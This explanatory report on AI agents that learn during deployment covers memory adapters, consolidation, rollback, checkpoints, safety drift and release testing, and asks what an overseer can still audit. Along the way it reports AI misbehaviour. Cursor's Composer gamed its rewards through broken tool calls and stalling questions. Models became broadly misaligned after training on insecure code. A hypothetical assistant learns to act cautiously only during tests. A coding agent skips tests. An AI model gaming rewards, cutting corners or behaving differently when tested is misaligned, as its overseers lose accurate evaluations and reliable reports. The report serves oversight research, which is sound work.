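1. **Read.** The frozen language model processes a session, and the hypernetwork collects the hidden states from all its layers. It compresses them into a fixed number of vectors, called slots.
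2. **Carry.** The slots from earlier sessions guide this reading, so what the system takes from Wednesday's session depends on what it already holds from Tuesday's. The slots then exchange information with one another.
3. **Gate.** For each slot, the hypernetwork computes a number g between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the old content to replace.
4. **Decode.** After the last session, the hypernetwork turns the slots into a rank-8 adapter for one feed-forward matrix in every block.

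The gate follows the rule

Q_t = normalise( (1 − g) Q_{t−1} + g x_t )

where Q_{t−1} is a slot's old content and x_t is the new reading. Leaving the normalisation aside, a slot with g = 0.1 at every session keeps 12% of its original content after twenty sessions. With g = 0.5 it keeps about a millionth. A well-trained gate would use low values for lasting facts and high ones for details that change.

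For Qwen3-4B, the adapter has 3.54 million weights and takes up about 7 megabytes, whether the user has had five sessions or fifty. Suri and Manocha use gradient steps only in advance, to train the hypernetwork by context distillation from a teacher that sees the whole history. They generated about 900,000 training histories from invented people, including events that contradict earlier ones, so the system would learn to prefer the latest value. Every base model needs its own hypernetwork.

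CLAM also keeps the sessions as text. For each question, a search returns the five most similar passages, and the model answers with both the passages in its context and the adapter in its weights.

### What the adapter adds to retrieval

Suri and Manocha tested CLAM on two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo (1,540 questions) and LongMemEval-S (173). The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-4B's answers that a grading model accepted. Mem0 is a system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them as text.

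| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter and retrieval (CLAM) | 51.6 | 43.4 |
| Retrieval alone | 40.6 | 41.6 |
| Adapter alone | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.4 | 49.7 |

Adding the adapter to retrieval raised the score on LoCoMo by 11 points. The gain was 13.7 points when the search had missed the evidence and 9.7 when it had found it. The adapter still added 5 points when Suri and Manocha put the right passages directly in the context. On LongMemEval-S the gain was only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance.

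CLAM didn't beat every baseline. Mem0 scored about six points higher on LongMemEval-S with Qwen, and CLAM scored higher than Mem0 on LoCoMo, but neither difference is statistically significant. Mem0 was clearly ahead on LoCoMo questions that combine several pieces of evidence, at 58.2% to 45.7%. On a subset of 180 LoCoMo questions, TMEM, which retrains an adapter for each question, scored 43.3% with Qwen to CLAM's 41.7%, a difference of three questions. When Suri and Manocha fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights on each conversation, the model got 38.9% of that subset right, compared with 21.7% for CLAM's adapter alone. Full fine-tuning did worse than the adapter on the longer histories of LongMemEval-S, at 7.5% to 15.0%.

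CLAM's strongest advantage is efficiency. CLAM processed one LoCoMo conversation in 10.3 seconds. Mem0 needed 201 seconds and about 49 language model calls, and TMEM needed 459 seconds and 315 gradient steps for every question.

It is harder to say how much of the adapter's contribution is memory. When Suri and Manocha discarded the carried state at every session, Qwen's adapter still scored 17.2% on LoCoMo, compared with 22.0% for the full version. With Mistral-7B, discarding the state made no real difference (24.1% and 23.8%). Qwen scored only 3.9% on the subset with no memory at all, so the adapter helps, but part of the gain may come from a general readiness to attempt an answer. Testing an adapter built from another person's conversations would help check this. On a stricter measure, whether the output contains the reference answer word for word, the adapter alone scored 4.4%, and adding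 it to retrieval raised the score from 19.6% to 21.6%.

LongMemEval-S includes 29 questions about facts that changed during the conversations, which bear directly on correcting a false lesson. With Qwen, retrieval alone got 18 right, the adapter alone got 3, and the two together got 16. The difference between 18 and 16 means little with so few questions, but the results show no sign that the adapter helped the model use the newer fact. If the coding agent's user insisted on Friday that the integration tests must always run, the agent would probably have to get that correction from the text channel.

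The tests covered English conversations and models with two to seven billion weights, and Suri and Manocha say that code remains untested. *RPMem* (2026), a similar memory carried across sessions, outperformed both an empty context and the full history by 6 to 20 points on five base models, so the approach isn't limited to one design. That test also used conversations and was about users' preferences.

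### Versions, mixtures and missing records

TTT-E2E without its resets would be very hard to keep records for. A session of 128K tokens would produce 128 sets of weights, none of them a natural version, because each update comes when a batch fills up, perhaps in the middle of a command. In the 24-block model, the updated layers contain 88 million weights, or about 176 megabytes at two bytes each, so saving every step would take more than 22 gigabytes per session. A developer would more likely save the weights once at the end of the session, and then could not tell which of the 128 updates changed the agent's behaviour.

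The developer also could not subtract the update from the batch that contained Tuesday's note, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and those depend on all the earlier batches. Removing the note would mean returning to weights saved before it and repeating every later update with the same tokens in the same order. Even that would be artificial, because the agent wrote some of those tokens itself and would have written something else without the false lesson.

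CLAM's adapters are easier to archive by session, because each session has a clear end. A year of daily adapters at 7 megabytes each would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. But each adapter mixes content from all the sessions so far, and no slot is reserved for a single session. The old slots also guide the reading of each new session, so Tuesday's content influences what the system takes from Wednesday's. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write that recurrent memories in general have this limitation. Their size is bounded, but nobody can recover or remove an observation once it is in the state.

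As with nightly training, deleting Tuesday's note from the text store leaves the weights unchanged. With CLAM, however, the developer can delete Tuesday's session and run the hypernetwork over all the others to produce a new adapter that contains nothing from that session. This takes about ten seconds for a LoCoMo conversation of 24,000 tokens, far less time than retraining, though a coding agent's logs would be much longer. It works only if someone has kept the original sessions.

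*DPPM* (2026) compiles each segment of the history into its own compact memory, then combines these in order and produces an adapter from the result. This design might reduce the computation needed for removal even further. If the system saved the separate memories, a developer could leave out Tuesday's and combine the rest without processing all the text again. The saved memories would be lists of numbers, so the developer would need a label on each one to know which was Tuesday's, and the original log to know what was in it.

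## What an overseer can no longer check after consolidation

On Wednesday the coding agent skips the integration tests on a payment module, and somebody has to find out why. It might be the user, an engineer at the company that runs the agent, or an outside auditor. Any of them can be the overseer, and an overseer may need to do five things:

1. Read what the agent learned, in a form that a person can judge to be true or false.
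2. Trace a behaviour to the episode it came from.
3. Undo one lesson and keep the others.
4. Delete one person's data, along with everything derived from it.
5. Know whether the results of earlier tests still hold.

The table shows how each task would go for Tuesday's note, first if the agent had kept it only as text and then if it had also trained on it.

| Task | Text store | Changed weights | Where the ability disappears |
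|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search for "integration tests" and read the note | Question or test the agent and infer the lesson | Partly at rewriting, fully at the update |
| Trace | Check which entries the agent retrieved on Wednesday | No entry to check, since all the weights act on every task | At rewriting if the examples carry no source label, otherwise at the update |
| Undo | Delete or correct the note | Train against the lesson, or go back to older weights and lose later lessons too | At the update |
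| Delete | Remove the log, the note and any summaries of them | Retrain without the data | At the update |
| Know whether tests hold | The model is the same, but the store may have changed its behaviour | The tests measured different weights | When the new weights go into use |

The third column assumes that the overseer has only the current weights. Saved checkpoints and source records can restore part of what is missing.

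### Where the link to Tuesday breaks

Collection and selection leave all five abilities intact, because the full log stays in the store. Rewriting is the first step that does damage, because it drops the demonstration. After it, nobody can tell which of the night's training examples came from Tuesday unless the program copies a session number into each one.

According to Ding and colleagues, this is the usual pattern. Consolidation tends to destroy provenance, the record of where information came from, before anything else, because it merges many sourced episodes into one unsourced summary. No later step can recover the lost provenance. They propose storing each memory as a record with eight fields, including its content, its sources, the users and tasks it applies to, who authorised its use, and the actions it has influenced. Most memory systems store only the content explicitly. For Tuesday's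 note, the field for where it applies could have limited it to "this feature, before the demonstration", which would have made the note true.

Careful labelling can prevent the damage done when memories are rewritten, but not the damage done when the weights are updated. The labels stay in the training file, and a weight has no field to record who changed it. Ding and colleagues write that memory held in weights "has no tombstone", the marker that a database leaves in place of a deleted record so that its copies can be found and removed. None of the work on such memory in their survey offers a way to trace a behaviour to one update and reverse it without repeating the training history. A developer who keeps each night's adapter separate can remove a single night's, but this also removes everything else the agent learned that night.

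Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 88 deal with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback. The rollback count combines three different operations: restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task, and, most rarely, reversing an effect in the outside world. If the agent releases the payment module on Wednesday and the module charges customers twice, restoring Monday's weights will not refund them.

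### Asking the agent what it learned

An overseer who can't read the weights can still ask the agent, "Does this user mind if you skip the integration tests?" But the answer may depend heavily on the wording, as Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ForgetBench* for facts they had edited into models.

Each model received up to 500 edits, one after another. Each edit calculated a targeted weight change for a single fact, such as changing an invented person's age from 79 to 22. After every ten edits, the model was tested on all the facts edited so far. One score, retention, is the accuracy on earlier edits when the question has its original wording. Another is the accuracy on paraphrased questions minus the accuracy on the originals.

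With an editing method called AlphaEdit, DeepSeek-R1 7B had a retention of 97.9% on isolated facts. But its accuracy was 93 percentage points lower on paraphrases, so it answered at most about 7% of those correctly. Qwen-2.5 7B retained 88.5%, and its accuracy was 56 points lower on paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions about connected facts, such as who followed whom on a simulated social network, the gap for the DeepSeek model was smaller, at 33 points. The three other editing methods had small gaps on the isolated facts, mainly because their retention never exceeded 7%.

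Gu and colleagues tested only knowledge editing, and only on synthetic facts. Distillation from varied examples may well produce knowledge that survives rewording better. Still, the result shows how a simple probe could mislead the coding agent's overseer. An engineer might edit the weights so that the agent answers "yes, the user minds", ask the same question again and get the right answer, yet the agent might still skip the tests when given a ticket about the payment module. A reassuring answer before any repair would also be weak evidence. The overseer can learn more by asking the question in many different ways, and more still by watching the agent on real tasks, which is part of the release tests.

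### Safety training can fade without any bad data

Training can also change behaviour that none of the examples mention. Researchers have measured this most often for refusals.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests. Next they trained a LoRA adapter on one of three harmless tasks: school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. They then gave the model harmful requests from three test sets and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer.

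| Training method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety examples. LwF penalises changes in the model's last hidden states on the new task's data, so it needs no old examples. DER is a form of replay. It stores some safety examples together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the new model for drifting from those scores:

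loss = loss on new task + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²

DER needed few stored examples (250 for the mathematics task). When Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the training data with harmful examples, attack success rates were 77% to 87% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% to 5.9% with DER. With 20% harmful data in the mathematics task, the rate rose to 55.6% with LwF but was 3.5% with DER.

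DER also had drawbacks. In the tests with harmful data, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the harmless mathematics task was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. The tests used LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how DER would affect a current frontier model.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. This is closer to the situation of an agent that learns every night, which goes through many updates. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% before training to an average of 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B,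 the average was 16.6%.

Their remedy needs no stored safety examples. For each batch, a program discards examples with unusually high or low losses and computes each remaining example's gradient. It then trains only on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. This lowered the average rates to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. Training on a random fifth gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement. The largest gradients tended to come from questions with very short reference answers, where the model would normally have written at length. Filtering took 51% more computation, and results varied a lot from stage to stage.

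Some standard precautions did poorly in the same test. EWC helped Qwen2.5-7B a good deal but Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. Penalising KL divergence from the original model left the rates at 33.5%, 43.6% and 17.8%. This is surprising because Marek and colleagues had good results with a KL penalty, though they computed theirs on replayed text and were protecting general knowledge. DER also penalises drift on old examples, so the text used to compute the penalty may matter more than the type of penalty.

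Like STABLE's gate, this filter could block a correction. If the user insists on Friday that the integration tests must always run, training examples based on that message would contradict the agent's current behavior and probably produce large gradients.

A third approach, PACT, protects specific tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its unaligned base and identified the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most on harmful requests, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, but doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. During fine-tuning, PACT keeps the model's confidence on such tokens close to that of the aligned model and leaves other tokens mostly free to change. In tests with up to 10% harmful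 data, attack success rates were between 5.75% and 9.27% on one benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

So there are workable defences for refusals, but most require a developer to have named the behaviour in advance and to have either examples of it or words that mark it. The habit of running a forty-minute test suite before a merge isn't concentrated in 50 tokens, and a store of safety examples would contain it only if somebody had thought to add it.

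### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training can also produce new bad behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a mere loss of refusals. In the original 2025 experiment, a model learned from 6,000 examples to write insecure code without telling the user. It then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends this experiment.

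When a nightly training mix combines bad examples with good ones, the good ones can mostly confine the resulting misalignment to contexts that a standard test doesn't cover. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to give the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the coding data. With that instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

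Training on good data afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is small but still above the original model's zero.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When the same instruction appeared at test time, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't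 eliminate it. An agent that trains on its own sessions may therefore run a somewhat lower risk, although self-written data didn't show the same benefit with Qwen3-32B.

In a control for the original experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared from standard tests. (Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1, at 7.1%, when the test questions also mentioned a class.) Tuesday's log resembles this control because it contains a user who approves the shortcut and a situation that explains it. Rewriting removes the situation, and what remains looks more like an assistant that quietly cuts corners. Skipping tests is a much milder fault than planting security holes, so the false lesson may never spread to other behavior, but an overseer couldn't tell whether it would by reading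 the twenty examples.

There is also no agreed theory that predicts the spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says the competing explanations haven't been tested against one another because each rests on different data and models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports one of them. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's hidden states that exists before fine-tuning and is used when the model is trained on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Blocking them in the weight gradients instead left it at 26.6%, and editing the weights after training didn't remove the disposition. If this holds more widely, an overseer who steps in only after the update is too late to use the most effective method.

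### Why test results expire

All these side effects matter for the fifth audit task, because a test result describes only the weights that the tester measured. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the problem for a government institute that receives a model M, tests it and writes a report. If the model keeps learning in use, its users get M′, then M″, and the report describes a system that no longer exists.

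The article's example is CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months, without anyone attacking it. It picks up knowledge about exploiting software from security researchers who have honest reasons to discuss it. Users who object when CodeBot refuses a request usually turn out to be legitimate, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

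The coding agent's Tuesday fits the second pattern, with approval in place of complaint. If an auditor had correctly found on Monday that the agent always ran the integration suite before a merge, that finding would have been out of date by Wednesday.

Such an evaluation may lose its validity suddenly, although the article's term "half-life" suggests a gradual decline. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work in which a model's safety held steady under small changes to its weights and then collapsed past a certain point. If nightly consolidation has the same effect, ten nights without a problem would be little evidence that the eleventh will be safe.

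The article proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before somebody has to test it again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limit on weight changes isn't enough, because a layer whose own weights have barely moved can still amplify a shift in the signals it receives. Limiting changes in those signals on a reference set isn't enough either, because the model may behave differently on inputs unlike that set. The other proposals are detailed logs of what the model learned, a separation between parts that learn and parts that hold safety behaviour, and continuous certification. According to the article, none of them is fully developed. It also warns that a model tested all the time may learn from the tests, though an agent that trains nightly could avoid this by keeping test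 sessions out of its training logs.

Freezing the weights lets a tester repeat an old test on the same model and attribute any difference to something else, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* argues that a fixed system also becomes less safe as the world around it changes, and that people then have to intervene, which carries its own risks. That is a fair point about software libraries and security threats.

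### Text stores fail too

An agent with frozen weights and a growing text memory also changes its behaviour, and tests of the model without that memory don't cover the change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents that stored their experience and reused it in simulated household and web tasks. Attack success rose sharply early on and then stayed high. No model recovered its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

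Text consolidation can also ruin good information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update its written lessons after each. With those lessons in its context, it failed 46% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle, so bad luck on the retest can't explain the drop. Over ten repetitions with a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

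Much of the harm came from rewriting old notes. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote its notes, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records with no consolidation. Stronger models and more freedom didn't prevent the decline. When coding agents managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping some of the benefit.

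One cause that Zhang and colleagues identify is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. For example, lessons about moving an object misled an agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Tuesday's note had the same fault before any weights changed. An overseer could read it on Tuesday evening, find it clear and plausible, and leave it in place.

A readable note may also have no influence on what an agent does. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four memory systems across nine sets of tasks, with the agents' weights frozen. Removing or scrambling the raw records of past attempts usually lowered performance. Corrupting the condensed lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant ones or strings of symbols, hardly changed performance on most tasks. In one system that stored only condensed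 lessons, removing them hurt performance, but replacing them with symbols did little harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents were responding partly to the presence of a block of text.

They attribute this partly to lessons too vague to guide a decision. The IBM agent's guidelines were more specific, and they lost most of their benefit when Jayaram and colleagues compressed them, so agents probably do use detailed notes. Tuesday's note is quite specific, but an overseer who deletes it and leaves the session's raw log in the store may still have removed the less influential record.

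Ding and colleagues found that forgetting in text systems usually means lowering an entry's rank or removing it from one index, while summaries made from it remain. The audit tasks of deleting data and tracing behaviour also conflict. A log that nobody can alter is the best tool for tracing a behaviour, but it preserves the data that a person may have asked the company to delete.

An overseer can easily test the effect of a memory stored as text by removing it and running the agent again. Zhang and colleagues did this with a suspect entry in the memory of an agent using a simulated web shop. The agent's success rate went up, because the entry had been leading it to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. The coding agent's overseer could similarly run the payment task several times with Tuesday's records in the store and several times without them. Once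 the lesson is in the weights, the equivalent comparison requires training a second model on everything except Tuesday's records.

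## Checkpoints, rollback and tests before release

A company that saved the weights from before Tuesday night's update can make a cheaper comparison by running the payment task several times on the old version and several times on the new one, with the same text store. If only the new version skips the integration tests, the update probably changed the behaviour, though the comparison can't show which session caused the change. The company can also restore the old version the same day.

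### What to save

A file of weights (or an adapter and its base model) is enough to run an old version again. Resuming training exactly as before usually also requires the saved state of the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. If two copies of a model have the same weights but different averages, they give the same answers until the next night's training, which changes their weights differently.

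In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) restarted training from a checkpoint and reproduced all 2.8 billion weights of a model bit for bit. This worked because he had logged the order of the examples, the random seed and the learning rate for every small batch in the first run, and used the same software and hardware for the second. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a checkpoint.

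For the coding agent, a complete record of one night would contain the following:

| Saved item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights, or the adapter and the exact base model | Running the version again |
| Optimiser state | Continuing its training as before |
| Data manifest: which sessions and training examples, in what order | Knowing what went into the update |
| Code, settings, random seeds and software versions | Repeating the update |
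| Test results, with the tests themselves | Comparing versions on the same tasks |

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends adding a change log with each update's expected effects, and a written decision to release it.

Most of the storage goes to the model's weights and the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for them. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Adam's two averages per weight add another 64 gigabytes if each is a four-byte number.

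| Saved every night | One version | 365 versions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16 GB | 5.8 TB |
| All weights and Adam's averages | 80 GB | 29 TB |
| A 40 MB adapter | 40 MB | 15 GB |

The adapter row excludes the one copy of the base model that all the adapters share. A company can afford any of these options for one agent, but 10,000 users with their own full copies would need 58 petabytes a year for the weights alone. The company could keep every checkpoint from the last month and one per week from before then, which would reduce 365 checkpoints to about 78.

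An archive of checkpoints also makes it harder to delete a person's data. If a customer's details entered the weights in March, every later checkpoint may contain traces of them, and restoring one of those checkpoints would bring the traces back into use.

### Finding the first bad night

Suppose nobody notices the skipped tests for a year. The original version runs the integration suite and the latest one, number 365, doesn't. Finding the first version that skips the suite could take hundreds of checks if the tester goes through them in order, but repeated halving takes about nine. The tester checks a version in the middle, keeps the half that starts with a good version and ends with a bad one, and repeats.

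Suppose the fault entered on night 200. Version 182 is tested first and passes, so the fault came later. Versions 273, 227 and 204 then fail, so the fault was present by version 204. Versions 193 and 198 pass, 201 fails, 199 passes and 200 fails, so version 200 is the first bad one. Nine halvings are enough for up to 512 versions, because 2⁹ = 512.

The search finds the first bad version only if the fault persists once it appears. If the agent started skipping tests on night 100, resumed testing on night 150 and started skipping tests again on night 300, version 182 would pass. The search would then lead to night 300, when the fault returned, and miss its first appearance on night 100.

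In practice, faults can appear after some updates and shrink after later ones. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained planners for self-driving cars, the programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of traffic scenes in turn. In one run, a planner's average simulation score started at 0.528, had fallen to 0.198 after the sixth update and rose to 0.378 after the seventh.

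Each test also needs enough runs to detect an intermittent fault. An agent that skips the suite one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, but its chance of passing all of 21 runs is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9%. Nine tests would then take at most 189 runs. These needn't take forty minutes each, since the tester can stop a run as soon as the agent starts the suite or closes the task without running it.

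### What rollback throws away

Going back to version 199 removes the false lesson along with everything the agent learned on the following 166 nights. Some of that may be very important, such as a new rule about handling customers' card numbers. The agent could also learn the false lesson again, because rollback restores the weights but leaves the text store unchanged. Tuesday's note and any later logs of skipped tests could still be used in the next night's training.

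It is tempting to subtract only the bad update. After n nights, the weights are the starting weights plus n changes:

θ_n = θ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n

But, as with the batches in test-time training, each change depends on the weights it started from. Suppose a single weight w sets how readily the agent skips tests, and each night's training moves w halfway towards the value that suits that day's examples. On Monday, w is 0. Tuesday's examples teach a false lesson and suit w = 4, so w rises to 2. Wednesday's and Thursday's examples suit w = 0, so w falls to 1 and then to 0.5. Subtracting Tuesday's change of +2 gives −1.5, but without Tuesday's update w would have stayed at 0. Wednesday's and Thursday's training had already undone most of the false lesson, so subtraction removes much of it a second time.

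The optimiser's memory adds to the problem. *Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) studied an optimiser called online L-BFGS, which stores how the gradient changed over its last few steps and uses this to choose the next one. In one simulation of deleting recent examples, correcting only the weights cut the initial distance from the state that training without those examples would have produced from 331 to 123, but made much less difference to the error that built up over later updates. Repeating the recent steps without the deleted examples restored that state exactly. When the deleted examples were older, repeating the same short run of steps did not work, because their influence had passed into later weights and later memory.

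These were small problems with a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to settle in, and language models rarely use this optimiser. A company could also clear the optimiser's memory before each night's training. Each night's weights would still depend on the previous night's, so removing Tuesday's lesson exactly would still mean repeating the later nights' training from the original records.

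### Adapters and exact rollback

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes "reversible behavioral learning", which keeps the base model frozen and puts everything new into an adapter. Unloading the adapter then restores the original behaviour. Konduru measures recovery with

recoverability = 1 − KL(original ‖ after rollback) / KL(original ‖ adapted)

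In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, rollback removed all of the change in behaviour produced by the adapter method (a score of 1) and none of the change produced by altering the weights directly (a score of 0).

The first result is true by construction, because removing the adapter leaves the frozen base weights unchanged. The second result follows from how Konduru set up the comparison, which did not let ordinary fine-tuning keep a copy of its original weights, although the adapter method's frozen base model is such a copy. With a checkpoint, ordinary fine-tuning would also score 1, as a proposition in the paper implies, because identical weights give zero divergence.

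The figures are also inconsistent. One table lists recoverability as 0 at every model size when weights are changed directly. Another lists it as 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, although the description of the experiments mentions only the two smaller sizes. Konduru takes the second table as evidence that recovery gets worse with scale, but three results that rise and then fall are not enough to establish that trend.

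Adapters still make saving a version every night about 400 times cheaper. But unloading the coding agent's only adapter would return it to the base model, with no memory of this user. To restore Monday's version, the company needs Monday's adapter file. Separate nightly adapters don't solve this either if each was trained on top of the earlier ones, since removing one from the middle is the same subtraction as before.

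Removing an adapter after merging it into the base weights may also fail to restore the original weights exactly, because computers store weights with limited precision. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.07 to 9.97 gives 10.04, which it stores as 10.0. Subtracting 0.07 then gives 9.93 instead of the original 9.97. A developer who wants exact rollback can keep the adapter separate or save the weights before merging.

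### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates the model in its coding tool from live use far more often than once a night. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. The cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the system collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
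2. A program turns the users' reactions into rewards, for example according to what happens to the edits the model makes.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The company runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and puts it into use if there are no significant regressions.

The system trains on rewards from many users' sessions rather than distilling an episodic store. It doesn't write lessons down, so there is no note like Tuesday's. The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce, but the signal is still noisy, and each update needs a very large batch that one user's agent could never supply.

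Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. With the improved Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. These measures also would not reveal the coding agent's fault until the software failed.

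Composer also learned two ways to game its rewards. One was to make a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. The system originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer never received the bad reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The problem was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do, but the company noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and it changed the reward function.

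Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, so each attempt serves as a bug report. That was true of the refusal to edit, which was visible on a chart. But when a user approves a shortcut, it earns a good reward and produces no bug report.

Keeping checkpoints for rollback also takes more storage at this scale. Composer 2.5, a later model, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A checkpoint at two bytes per weight would take about 2.1 terabytes, and saving one every five hours would add up to 3.6 petabytes a year.

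### Which version to compare with

A test before release needs an earlier version to compare the new one with. If the company uses only the previous version and allows a drop of up to five points, ten updates that each lose four points will all pass, and the agent will have lost forty points. Comparing only with the original version can miss the loss of later improvements. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a skill that succeeds 30% of the time at first, improves to 90% and later falls to 26%. The last version passes because it is within five points of the original, even though the skill has lost all of its improvement.

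Li, Mao and colleagues compare every update with the deployed version and count the cases that the deployed version passes but the update fails. This count can reveal damage that doesn't show up in an average. In one run with replay, the drop in driving score could have been due to chance, but the final planner failed 9 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed one had passed. It also passed 5 that the deployed one had failed.

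The result also depended on the kind of test. An open-loop test compares the planner's intended path with what a human driver did, while a closed-loop test lets the planner drive in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next. The final version of one planner scored higher than the deployed version in 6 of 12 runs on the open-loop test, but lower in all 12 on the closed-loop test. For the coding agent, an open-loop test would compare its next command with the command in an old log, while a closed-loop test would let it finish the whole ticket. Only the closed-loop test would show what happens after the agent departs from the log.

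### When a test blocks good updates

A release test can also be too strict. Ma and Wu studied rules that accept an update only if tests show, with high confidence, that it improves the new task's score by at least five points and lowers no old task's score by more than five. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same cases and scores each case +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree.

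One standard rule uses only the fact that each score lies between −1 and 1. Its margin of error is

r = √( 2 ln(2m/α) / n )

where m is the number of comparisons, n is the number of pairs in each and α is the allowed chance of error. With three comparisons and α at about 3%, r reaches five points only at n = 4,229. The tester needs that many pairs even if the two versions never disagree, so an update that leaves an old skill completely unchanged could still fail the test for lack of evidence.

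A better rule counts the disagreements. If the new version lost more than 5% of the pairs, the chance of seeing no losses in 117 pairs would be at most 0.95¹¹⁷, or about 0.25%. That is low enough to accept that the old skill is intact, using 117 pairs instead of 4,229. Proving that performance on the new task has improved can take more pairs.

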